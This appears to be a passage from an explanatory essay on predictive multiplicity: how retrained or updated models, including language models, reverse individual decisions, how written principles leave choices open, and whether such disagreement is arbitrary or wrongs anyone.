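The second term, 2ε, limits how much the average error can differ, but many individual decisions can still change between models within a small margin. Cormier and colleagues defined churn by taking the difference between the two versions' errors in each case, ignoring its sign, and then averaging. The proof by Watson-Daniels and colleagues leaves out the step of ignoring the sign, so corrections and negative flips cancel. For the bank's update, this calculation gives 2 percent instead of 8.

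They also prove that a developer can't expect to lower churn by replacing the current model with another drawn at random from the same training process. Before anyone compares their predictions, both models have the same expected churn against any given successor.

To test how well the Rashomon set predicts churn, Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained small neural networks on three datasets. They first measured how many predictions differed between networks trained with different seeds. They then simulated a small update, where the old version was trained on 95 percent of the data and the new one on all of it, and a large update, where the old version was trained on only half. The last two columns show how many of the changed predictions were ones that the networks trained with different seeds had already disagreed on.

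| Data | Differed between seeds | Churn, small update | Churn, large update | Already disputed, small update | Already disputed, large update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.7% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 73% | 58% |
| Credit default | 5.3% | 2.9% | 5.0% | 85% | 47% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 78% | 68% |

On the mortgage data, only about one in 50 applicants was a disputed case, but these cases accounted for 78 percent of the reversals in the small update. Most of the decisions that changed had therefore already depended on chance in training. The method is less useful for large updates, where it missed between a third and a half of the reversals. It also hasn't been tested on new data that differs from the old, because the added records were a random sample of the same data. A recession that changed who repays would probably reverse decisions on which all the old models agreed.

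### Updates of language models

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied real updates of openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, released between December 2023 and April 2025. In 29 of the 30 combinations of update and test, the new version was more accurate on average. The table shows the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong.

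| Test | Qwen 2.5→3 | Llama 3→3.1 | Mistral 0.2→0.3 | Qwen 2→2.5 | Gemma 1.1→2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 29.3% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 41.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
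| MBPP (coding) | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 12.9% |

The highest rates need careful interpretation. Accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Mistral 0.2 answered only 449 of the 5,000 MATH problems correctly, and the 248 that its successor lost are about 5 percent of the whole test. These models are also small, and Sheng and Lu did not let them reason at length before answering. More accurate models leave less room for negative flips, since a new version that gets 3 percent of cases wrong can't have negative flips on more than 3 percent. The study also did not retrain the old versions, so it can't show how many flips were due to chance in training.

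Sheng and Lu then looked for a signal that would identify negative flips as they happen. They scored each signal by how often it ranks a random negative flip above a random answer that stayed correct, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's lack of confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. On HumanEval, it scored 0.80 for one update but 0.42 for another.

Their likely explanation is that the tasks produce different kinds of output. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so the model's confidence in it captures most of the relevant information. A program is long, and one wrong line can make it fail, however confident the model was when writing it. In one of their examples, the old version correctly counted the collisions between two groups of n cars as n × n, while the new version wrote a fluent formula that calculated something else.

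Comparing the two versions sometimes helped with such tasks. One signal measures how differently they rate the possible next words in the old version's answer. On HumanEval, adding this signal to confidence raised the score by 0.34 for the Gemma update but lowered it by 0.14 for Mistral. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from only 17 and 10 negative flips. However, larger tests also favored different signals for different updates.

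Confidence is also less useful in practice than these scores suggest, because the scores cover only questions that the old version got right, and a company often does not know which those are. When Sheng and Lu included all MMLU-Pro questions, the score of the new version's confidence fell to about 0.6, probably because the new version also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

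Updates can also change the standard that a model applies. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of several language models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed and counted a grade as correct if it matched a human assessor's. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got 6.7 percent of the grades that Llama 3 had gotten right wrong, although overall agreement with the assessors rose by more than half. The equivalent figure was 28.0 percent for the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, and only 2.3 percent for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

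Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the earlier version's correct grades, but their accuracy results imply that they are shares of all grades. Accuracy fell about 21 points, from about 58 percent for GPT-4o Mini to about 37 percent for GPT-5 Mini, whereas losing 28 percent of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades would lower accuracy by only about 16 points. The same correction makes the Llama result look worse, because Llama 3 was right only about 23 percent of the time, so a loss of 6.7 percent of all grades is more than a quarter of its correct ones.

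They also report that going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would lose the 21.8 percent of cases that the update had corrected. Subtracting the 6.7 percent that the update made worse gives its net gain of about 15 points.

The losses also depended on the instructions. A more elaborate procedure, in which the model grades a passage by checking it against a list of questions, reduced the loss from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini from 28.0 to 11.5 percent. But for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, it raised the loss from 4.8 to 11.5 percent. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the lost grades in the Gemini family. Under the elaborate procedure, it classified a third of them as cases where the new version's threshold was too strict, so that slightly relevant passages were graded as irrelevant, and 18 percent as cases where the new version's grade contradicted its own reasoning.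 The researchers checked only 50 of these classifications by hand, but if the classifications are right, some updates made the grading stricter without anyone changing the instructions.

### What an average gain leaves unanswered

Suppose one of the bank's 30 negative flips is a woman who would repay her loan. The old version accepted her and the new one refuses her. The new version makes 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants, which is a good reason for the bank to adopt it. But that improvement does not explain her refusal, because 20 corrections with no negative flips would have produced the same gain. The explanation would have to be about her case, for example that newer records show more defaults among people with her kind of income. That could justify the refusal even though the prediction about her is wrong. The bank has no such explanation if half of the models it could have trained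 on the new data would accept her.

Keeping every old decision would protect her, but it would also preserve all 100 of the old version's mistakes. Yan and colleagues note that copying the old model trivially avoids negative flips but leaves the error rate unchanged. The 50 people whose decisions the update corrects may include applicants who would repay but whom the old version refused. With zero churn, the bank would refuse them again and keep making the same mistakes about similar people who apply later.

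The bank wants the 50 corrections without the 30 negative flips, but it cannot tell them apart when it makes a decision. It can measure churn by running both versions on the same files. To count negative flips, it also needs to know who repaid, and it never learns that about people it refuses. When the versions disagree about a new applicant, the bank knows only that the new version was right in 50 of 80 such cases in the past. The new version is therefore more likely to be right, but it will still be wrong about roughly three in eight of these applicants.

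## Language models trained on the same principles

The bank eventually learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but many questions people ask language models have no such outcome to check. Suppose someone with a headache asks two models what to do, and the same company trained both on the same written principles. One replies "Take an aspirin" and the other replies "See a doctor". Neither reply is plainly wrong, so waiting will not show which model was right.

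### Four sources of variation

A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In fine-tuning, which is much shorter, it learns a task or a way of behaving, and developers usually introduce written principles at this stage. Chance affects both stages. It also affects the finished model's answer to a question, as does the question's wording.

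| What varies | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Ask one model the same question again |
| Wording of the prompt | Ask one model the same question in a different form |
| Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tune the same pretrained model again with a new seed |
| Pretraining run | Pretrain a new model on the same data and fine-tune it in the same way |

Any user can repeat or rephrase a question, but repeating the fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, and repeating the pretraining also takes a great deal of computing power. A user who gets a different reply from a retrained model therefore can't tell whether chance caused the difference.

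Language models can answer the same question differently even at a temperature of zero. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), a study of language models as judges, cites an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme with hypothetical legal disputes. At that setting, some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions when asked them again. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o.

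Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, isolated the effect of the prompt. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, such as with the options reordered. They always took the option that the model rated most probable, which ruled out random sampling as a cause of different answers. On a medical benchmark, one model with 20 billion weights was right about 29 percent of the time, and its accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between forms, yet its answers to 52 percent of the questions changed with the form. Low accuracy alone does not explain this, because on a benchmark of common misconceptions the same model was right only 20 percent of the time but mostly repeated the same errors, so just 23 percent of its answers changed.

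Consistent errors can be worse than inconsistent ones. When asked about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, a small Llama model picked different drugs depending on the order of the options. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions picked tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy. Repeating the question might have alerted a doctor to a problem with the first model, but it would have seemed to confirm the second model's answer.

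Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, studied the fine-tuning seed. They took RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that classifies text, and fine-tuned it five times for each of 13 language tasks, changing only the seed. They measured how much accuracy varied between the versions. If ζᵢ is the accuracy of version i, ζ̄ the average and S the number of versions, their measure is

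variance = √[(1/S) × Σᵢ (ζᵢ − ζ̄)²].

Because of the square root, this is really a standard deviation, in percentage points. They also measured average self-consistency, which they call consistency, and correct consistency, the share of questions that both versions in a pair, A and B, answer correctly. With N questions, yᵢ for a version's answer to question i and rᵢ for the right one,

correct consistency = (1/N) × Σᵢ [yᵢ(A) = yᵢ(B) = rᵢ].

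They averaged both measures over all ten pairs of versions. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Consistency | Correct consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 94.5% | 0.16 | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 85.1% | 0.24 | 94.8% | 82.4% |
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.83 | 79.1% | 58.0% |
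| Which cause or effect is more likely? | 73.2% | 12.83 | 67.6% | 57.0% |

The five versions had almost identical accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, but two of them still disagreed on about 5 percent of the questions. The low consistency on causes and effects, by contrast, came from large differences in accuracy. Some versions were worse than others, and a developer would have had a good reason to reject them.

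One of the study's other figures can't be right. Zhou and colleagues report a correct consistency of 52.3 percent for a task with an average accuracy of 90.3 percent, and infer that consistent predictions are not always accurate. But if two versions are each right 90 percent of the time, they must both be right at least 80 percent of the time.

The fine-tuning seed can also affect safety. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers fine-tuned two small models with different seeds on ordinary questions and answers that contained no safety material. They then gave each version 440 unsafe requests and calculated a harmfulness score, the share of requests it fulfilled. For one model, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. The range appears to come from tests at a temperature of 0.7, where random sampling also affects scores,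 so the seed may not account for all of it. At a temperature of zero, where only the seed differed, scores still varied somewhat. Every fine-tuned version was considerably more harmful than the original model, and the seed affected only how much more.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models and found that a model's pretraining run had more influence than its data on which requests it refused.

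### When principles leave the choice open

Written principles can prevent such differences only if they settle which reply is better. Buyl and colleagues determine this by comparing two replies under each principle, which can favor either reply or be indifferent. The principles agree if at least one favors a reply and none favors the other. They conflict if at least two favor different replies, and they are indifferent as a set if none favors either.

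Suppose the principles are to be helpful, avoid harm and refer people to experts. For someone with a headache, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful because they can act on it immediately, but "See a doctor" refers them to an expert. The principles conflict, so an annotator who marks one reply as better is deciding which principle matters more in this case. If someone needs an ambulance, "911" is better than "You should call the emergency telephone number", and none of the principles is a reason to prefer the vaguer reply. The principles give no reason to choose between "Hello" and "Hi there", so the annotator can pick either for any reason or none.

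Annotators have no discretion when the principles agree, so Buyl and colleagues count it as arbitrary when they choose the other reply anyway:

arbitrariness = choices against the principles / all choices made where the principles agree.

If the principles agree about 50 pairs of replies and an annotator picks the disfavored reply in 10 of them, the arbitrariness is 20 percent. Pairs on which the annotator has no preference do not count.

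When two principles conflict, the researchers measure how often each one wins. If an annotator prefers responses like "See a doctor" in 35 of 50 conflicts between referring to experts and being helpful, referring to experts wins 70 percent of the time. The researchers combine these results into a ranking of all the principles for each annotator, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The discrepancy between two annotators is the share of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite order.

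Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public datasets of human preferences about safety, HH-RLHF from Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF from a group at Peking University. They had GPT-4o judge which of two replies each of 21 principles favored. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs, and in the rest they either agreed or were all indifferent.

The table shows the results in percent. A reward model is trained to imitate human preferences, and developers use it to score a language model's replies during training.

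| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy with humans, HH | Discrepancy with humans, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.9 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |
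| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |

Tossing a coin would give an arbitrariness of about 50 percent, and two unrelated rankings would have a discrepancy of about the same size. The reward model had learned the human priorities quite well. But when Buyl and colleagues used reward models like it to fine-tune small language models, the language models did not learn those priorities. Llama-3's choices were no closer to the human ones after this training than before.

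The larger models also resolved some conflicts between principles differently from one another. For example, one user asked how to convince a friend of atheism. The first reply asked how belief in God might be good for the friend, which fit the principles of balance and avoiding harm better. The second asked how the user wanted to persuade the friend, which was more helpful and obedient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the first reply, as the human annotator had, while DeepSeek-V3 preferred the second.

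The measure of arbitrariness is open to a serious objection, because the human annotators had never seen the 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was harmful. When they chose against the principles, they were disagreeing with GPT-4o's reading of a list that someone else applied afterwards, and they may have had good reasons that the list omits. GPT-4o itself scores below 1 percent because its choices are compared with its own reading of the list. The definition of agreement is also weak, since the principles count as agreeing even if one slightly favors a reply and the other 20 favor neither. A principle against giving professional advice could then make a vague reply the only non-arbitrary choice. The figure of 28.9 percent shows that the list explains human choices poorly, but not that the annotators chose on a whim.

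The training method can also add randomness. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares replies using a written principle that the training program picks at random for each comparison. For the headache question, "Take an aspirin" is likely to win if the principle is helpfulness, and "See a doctor" if it is referral to experts. Over many comparisons, both principles influence the finished model, but nobody has decided how to balance them for a headache.

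### Whether better wording would settle more cases

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that developers can never fully solve this problem by writing more principles, or more precise ones. The argument draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Even a perfectly clear principle can leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle and how much weight to give it against others, so two people can follow the same principle and reach different reasonable judgments. Adding a rule to settle such cases does not help if someone still has to decide whether the new rule applies.

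Interpretation also continues throughout a conversation. According to hermeneutics, readers understand each part of a text in light of the whole and revise their view of the whole as they read on. If the person with the headache mentions in their third message that they take blood thinners, avoiding harm now requires correcting the earlier advice about aspirin.

Razeghi infers that developers should test models on the replies the models actually produce. A test that offers a model only "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor" can't show how often it would have asked about the person's symptoms first. The test result may therefore differ from the model's behavior in use, and the more the test's replies differ from those the model would write, the larger that gap can be.

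The argument shows that applying principles always takes some judgment, but not how much, and the amount determines how often models will disagree. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that careful wording can remove a lot of disagreement. They turned principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 56 rules and had five openly available models judge whether replies in real conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent.

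They then rewrote five rules on which different ways of reading led to different verdicts. They had one model judge each conversation under 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. To measure disagreement, they used entropy. If P(y) is the share of the 12 readings that give verdict y, then

entropy = −Σ P(y) × log₂ P(y).

For a yes-or-no verdict, entropy is 0 if all readings agree and 1 if they split evenly. One rule required replies to discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty. A revised version only forbade replies that promote or condone them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Changing a duty to respect everyone's privacy and other rights into a ban on infringing them lowered average entropy from 0.345 to 0.096.

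A soup recipe, for example, does not discourage torture, so a strict reader might say that it breaks the original rule, while a lenient reader would say that the rule doesn't apply. Both would pass it under the new wording, because it doesn't condone torture. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have been about conversations to which the rule was irrelevant, and better drafting can remove such disagreement.

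But the new rule is also less strict. If a user praises torture and the model changes the subject, the reply breaks the original rule and arguably satisfies the new one. Most of the seven people He and colleagues asked saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions they selected, but someone still had to decide that this loss was acceptable. The 12 readings also came from a single model, so the experiment does not show that different models would agree on the new rules. Rewording seems able to remove accidental vagueness, but it can't settle the choice between aspirin and the doctor unless the developer first decides which principle should take priority.

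### Learning from decided cases

Courts face the same problem, because legislators can't foresee every case. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares a language model to a judge. A judge starts with the written rule, looks at how earlier courts applied it and extends the pattern to the new case. If several extensions fit equally well, the judge considers justice or policy to choose between them and publishes the reasons, which guide later judges. A model likewise extends patterns from its training data to a new prompt, and its developers try to instill values that guide it when several replies would fit.

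Caputo draws on two theories of law. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should look for the principles that make the best sense of past decisions as a whole. Cass Sunstein emphasizes reasoning by analogy, in which people can agree that two cases are alike without agreeing on a deeper theory. Constitutional AI resembles Dworkin's approach because it starts from principles. Other researchers have taken an approach closer to Sunstein's by building collections of decided cases for models to reason from. Caputo argues for a more sophisticated combination of rules and cases, because each decided case makes the rule behind it more specific.

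In the headache example, a developer could keep the principles and add decisions with reasons. An otherwise healthy adult with a mild headache gets the advice about aspirin, because the risk is low and a doctor's visit would take time and money. Someone whose headache began after a fall should see a doctor, because aspirin can make bleeding worse. Neither decision mentions blood thinners, but the reason for the second also applies to a user who takes them and asks about a headache. Two models trained on these decisions and reasons should be more likely to give this user the same advice than two models trained only to be helpful and to refer people to experts.

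The comparison is limited because fine-tuning usually lacks the institutions that make a court's past decisions worth following. Buyl and colleagues point out that judges decide individual cases of great consequence, and that the law develops slowly enough for others to review and correct mistakes. Annotators make many small choices, usually without giving reasons, and a model can repeat the resulting pattern in millions of conversations at once. In a separate paper, He and colleagues add that these training methods have no equivalent of an appeal court that checks how lower courts interpret a rule. The comparison therefore supports recording reasons and reviewing decisions more than simply collecting more preferences. Developers could add both steps, but each example would be much more expensive.

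### Clear rules and vague standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 60, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Standards leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them. Most principles that developers write for chatbots are standards. Posner and Saran tested how consistently a language model applies each kind.

They reused an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 American federal judges to decide a hypothetical case. A passenger injured in a car accident had suffered $750,000 in damages for pain and similar harm. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law did not limit them, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Half of the versions took place in a Wyoming court, where a rule requires the law of the state where the accident happened. The others took place in a South Dakota court, where a standard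 requires the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both driver and passenger lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the driver or the passenger seemed more sympathetic.

The judges reached the legally correct result in 52 percent of cases. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same materials 25 times for each of the eight versions of the case, and it reached the correct result all 200 times. In an earlier study of a war-crimes case, they found that GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while judges did the reverse.

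The judges applied the limit on damages in only 31 percent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 percent. The gap was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard. Perhaps they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation, and the standard gave them more room to avoid doing so.

Posner and Saran are not sure these judges were wrong. The South Dakota standard lists several connections to weigh, including where the injury occurred, and one judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. If the standard allows that choice, GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota shows only that it always agreed with the experiment's designers. Its answers were still perfectly consistent, even though it ran at a temperature of 1.

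One reason to doubt that such consistency extends to a chatbot's principles is that GPT-5 had precedents to draw on, while a principle such as "be helpful" often comes without any. The materials included two decisions in which South Dakota's highest court had applied the law of the parties' shared home state, and GPT-5 cited both in an opinion that Posner and Saran reproduce. The standard was vague, but these decisions pointed to one answer, as Caputo would recommend.

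The other reason is that all 200 answers came from one model. Posner and Saran also ran the experiment on other models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 100 percent as well, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 75 percent. The last two did better under the rule than under the standard. GPT-4.1 always followed the standard and never the rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the driver and passenger lived. It was therefore as consistent as GPT-5, but the two models disagreed about every case in Wyoming, and a user could not have discovered this by asking either model again.

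When models are given only the principles, they agree much less. Zhang and colleagues gave three models from different companies the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether replies by OpenAI's models complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70 percent of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Many of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the same wording. The judges, which included Claude 4 Sonnet and o3, are older than today's best models, and newer ones may agree more. None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to fine-tune a current model several times on the same principles and compare the versions' replies.

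### When two acceptable answers differ

If two loan models disagree about an applicant, one of them is wrong, but two different replies to an open-ended question can both be good. For example, if two people ask a chatbot for a birthday poem, giving them different poems is harmless and probably better.

One way to test whether a difference matters is to imagine the two people swapping replies. If neither would have a reason to mind, the difference is harmless. Most differences in style, length and choice of examples pass this test. If two otherwise healthy people with mild headaches get different advice, one of them may spend time and money on an unnecessary visit to the doctor, which is a real but small harm. For a person with a stomach ulcer, the advice to take aspirin could be dangerous. It would be just as bad for them if every model gave it, so the disagreement between the models is only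 a clue that the advice is wrong for this person.

The same is true of factual questions. If one reply says a drug is safe in pregnancy and another says it isn't, at least one is wrong. Ganesh and colleagues found that existing methods for detecting false answers mainly detect inconsistent ones, so they would tend to miss the model that chose tetracycline every time. A developer who removes all variation from a model's factual answers may only have made its errors harder to notice.

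Some conflicts between principles exist only because an annotator has to choose between two fixed replies. A model that writes its own reply could suggest aspirin for an ordinary headache, say who should not take it, and list the symptoms that call for a doctor. It could also ask a question first. If such a reply satisfies both principles, it is better than either "Take an aspirin" or "See a doctor", and the developer should correct both replies rather than choose between them.

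The hardest cases are when one model helps and another refuses. Zhang and colleagues generated a test request for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Suppose one model writes the paragraph and another declines because the promise is misleading. There are arguments for both responses, but swapping the models would matter to the two people who asked, since one got what they needed for their meeting and the other got nothing. The Model Spec often does not settle how far a model should go. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 scenarios in which five OpenAI models strongly disagreed about which value to favor. In about 18 percent, the judging models still passed all five replies.

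How much such a refusal matters depends partly on its cause. If it came from randomness in how the model chooses words, the user may well get help by asking again. If it came from the wording of the request, rephrasing may be enough, although this favors users who know how to phrase a request. If it came from the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining run, the model will tend to refuse everyone who makes that request, however often they try, and they will have to find another model.

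An open-ended answer can also feed into a decision. Suppose an employer has a language model write a short assessment of each job applicant and interviews only the applicants with the most favorable assessments. For the same application, one version of the model emphasizes the applicant's skills and another emphasizes a two-year gap in employment. Both assessments are accurate and well written, and a careful reader might accept either. But only the first leads to an interview, so the choice of model matters as much to this applicant as it does to a loan applicant whom one model accepts and another refuses.

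## What makes a decision arbitrary, and whom it wrongs

A job applicant who misses an interview because one version of a model gave heavy weight to a gap in their employment could fairly call the decision arbitrary. But "arbitrary" has several meanings, and whether the employer has wronged the applicant may depend on which one applies. Creel and Hellman (2022) distinguish these meanings in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* and conclude that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. Their argument challenges the view that disagreement between equally accurate models is unfair in itself.

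### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

| Arbitrary as | What a refused loan applicant would be complaining about | Whether the complaint fits a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | Nobody could have known what the bank would decide | Often, because applicants rarely know how the model works |
| Unconstrained by rules | The bank made up its mind case by case | No, because the model applies one formula to everyone |
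| Made for no reason | The bank might as well have drawn lots | Only if the bank does draw lots |
| Ill-suited to the bank's aim | The bank's method is bad at finding people who repay | Only if the bank had evidence of a better method |

For each meaning of "arbitrary", Creel and Hellman ask whether the applicant has a right to what an arbitrary decision lacks. People have an interest in predictable decisions because they need to plan their lives, but that interest does not by itself give them a right to predictability.

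A fixed rule can still be too complicated for applicants to understand. American law requires lenders to explain refusals. Creel and Hellman think these explanations are meant to expose forbidden reasons such as race, show applicants what to improve, and let them correct a false record of bankruptcy, rather than to satisfy a right to understandable rules.

The complaint that a decision was made for no reason is hard to state precisely. An employer that hires by lottery ignores each applicant's merits, but it may have chosen the lottery as the fairest way to share out jobs. The employer then has a reason for its method, so the applicant must be objecting that the method does not serve the employer's interests.

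A decision can also be unreasonable from different points of view. A bank might refuse a loan to protect the housing market, to save the applicant from a ruinous default, or to avoid losing money. If the bank has a duty to protect the public or the applicant, neglecting that duty is wrong whether or not the decision is arbitrary. Creel and Hellman therefore measure arbitrariness by the bank's own aims.

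Lawyers sometimes mean something else by "arbitrary." *Opacity as Authority* (2025) calls a legal decision arbitrary if it comes without reasoning that others can examine and contest. Discretionary decisions can also lack stated reasons, but the law has authorized the official to decide without giving them. Stating reasons would not settle the complaint about equally accurate models, because a bank could honestly explain either model's decision.

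### Uncertainty, variance and developers' choices

A prediction can be uncertain without being arbitrary. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, and every good model gives Maria a 52 percent chance. Nobody can be confident that she will repay, but she gets the loan whichever model the bank uses. For another applicant, Tom, half of the good models give a 90 percent chance and the other half give 10 percent, so whether he gets the loan depends on which model the bank uses.

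In their review *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh and colleagues define uncertainty as covering every model the data could support, and multiplicity as covering only the Rashomon set, the models good enough to deploy. To compare the two, they average the models' probabilities for each outcome and calculate the entropy of the result. The average probability is 52 percent for Maria and 50 percent for Tom, so the entropy is about 1, the maximum, for both. Entropy includes the noise that affects all models as well as the disagreement between them. Self-consistency does distinguish the two cases, at 1 for Maria and about 0.5 for Tom.

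Variance, in statistics, is the part of a model's error that comes from its sensitivity to the particular data it learned from. Multiplicity is broader, because it also covers differences that come from the seed or the type of model. Cooper and colleagues derived self-consistency from variance. If B₀ of B models refuse a person and B₁ accept, and the two kinds of mistake cost C₁ and C₂, then

variance = (C₁ + C₂) × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1)).

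Doubling both costs in this formula doubles the variance, even if the same models still disagree. Cooper and colleagues therefore left the costs out of self-consistency, which measures only disagreement.

Models differ because developers make different choices. Ganesh and colleagues sort these choices into three kinds by the thinking behind them, though most real choices are a mixture. A choice is intentional if the developer knows its effect and wants it, such as using a simple model so that staff can follow its decisions. It is conventional if the developer makes it out of habit, for convenience or for lack of an alternative, such as using a popular neural network where a simpler model would do. It is arbitrary if the developer can learn its effect only by training the model, such as the choice of random seed.

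A bank could defend an intentional choice to a refused applicant. For a conventional choice, it could say only that other banks do the same, and it could give no reason for choosing its random seed. But the framework classifies developers' choices, and an arbitrary choice does not make every resulting decision arbitrary. If changing the seed would reverse 100 of 1,000 loan decisions, the other 900 applicants can't attribute their decisions to the seed.

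### Why an arbitrary decision may wrong nobody

Creel and Hellman write about areas such as hiring and lending, where no specific criteria bind the decision-maker. Their argument has three steps:

1. On the most plausible reading of the complaint, a refusal is arbitrary if the lender adopted a method that, on the available evidence, serves the lender's own aims badly.
2. Nobody has a general duty to others to pursue their own aims efficiently.
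3. A lender that makes an isolated arbitrary refusal therefore does not wrong the applicant, unless it also breaches some other duty.

Under this definition, whether a method is arbitrary depends on its results over many cases. Every method makes mistakes, so refusing one good applicant does not show that a method is arbitrary. The applicant would have to show that another method would have served the lender better overall. Arbitrariness also depends on the lender's evidence, because a lender that trusts good test results acts sensibly even if the method later performs badly. A duty to use whichever method is in fact best would sometimes require lenders to act against their evidence.

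Creel and Hellman's argument depends mainly on the claim about duties. Suppose an employer interviews only people who enjoy puns. This is a foolish way to find good staff, and the business will probably suffer. But a rejected candidate who complains that the policy is foolish implies that the employer had a duty to the candidate to look after its own interests, which would be a strange duty. The employer should consider how its decisions affect candidates, but Creel and Hellman do not see how a duty to run its business well follows from that.

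Acting on some reasons does wrong people, but not because the decision is arbitrary. An employer that rejects someone because of their race wrongs them even if race correlates with something the employer wants to know. In that case, the decision is not arbitrary by this definition. Requiring employers to have sensible reasons may still be useful, because it can expose discrimination they are trying to hide.

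Creel and Hellman allow several exceptions. An employer that promises to use certain criteria wrongs applicants if it ignores them. Applicants who spend time applying because of the announced criteria may also have a claim, though Creel and Hellman are less sure about this. But if an employer interviews three people and then realizes that the job needs different skills, it does not seem to wrong them by hiring someone else. In criminal justice, the interests at stake create duties of accuracy, so an arbitrary method can wrong a defendant. Creel and Hellman also object when one flawed method excludes the same people from many employers or lenders at once.

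### What the argument implies for equally accurate models

Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 candidates for a job, ten of whom are qualified. One model selects all ten except Juan, and another selects all ten except Alice. Each model is wrong about one person in 1,000, so it is 99.9 percent accurate (Creel and Hellman put it at 99.99). They describe choosing a best model as "nonarbitrary in the sense of instrumental rationality", but add that the employer has "no self-interested reason" to prefer one equally good model to another.

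Together these remarks imply, though Creel and Hellman do not spell it out, that an employer can have a good reason to use either model but no reason to choose one over the other. Both models serve the employer's aim equally well, so using either one is not arbitrary by their definition, and Juan can't point to a better method that the employer should have used. But the employer also can't tell him why he missed out and Alice didn't. The employer is like a shopper choosing between two identical tins of soup, except that the employer's choice makes a great difference to Juan.

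Other scholars count this kind of disagreement as arbitrary. Creel and Hellman cite Citron and Pasquale, who compared the scores that the three American credit bureaus gave the same people. For 29 percent of consumers, the scores differed by at least 50 points. Citron and Pasquale infer that many of the scores were arbitrary. By Creel and Hellman's definition, possibly none of them were, because all three bureaus could be using equally good methods. The bureaus may also have held different records about the same people, so the gaps may not come only from their scoring methods.

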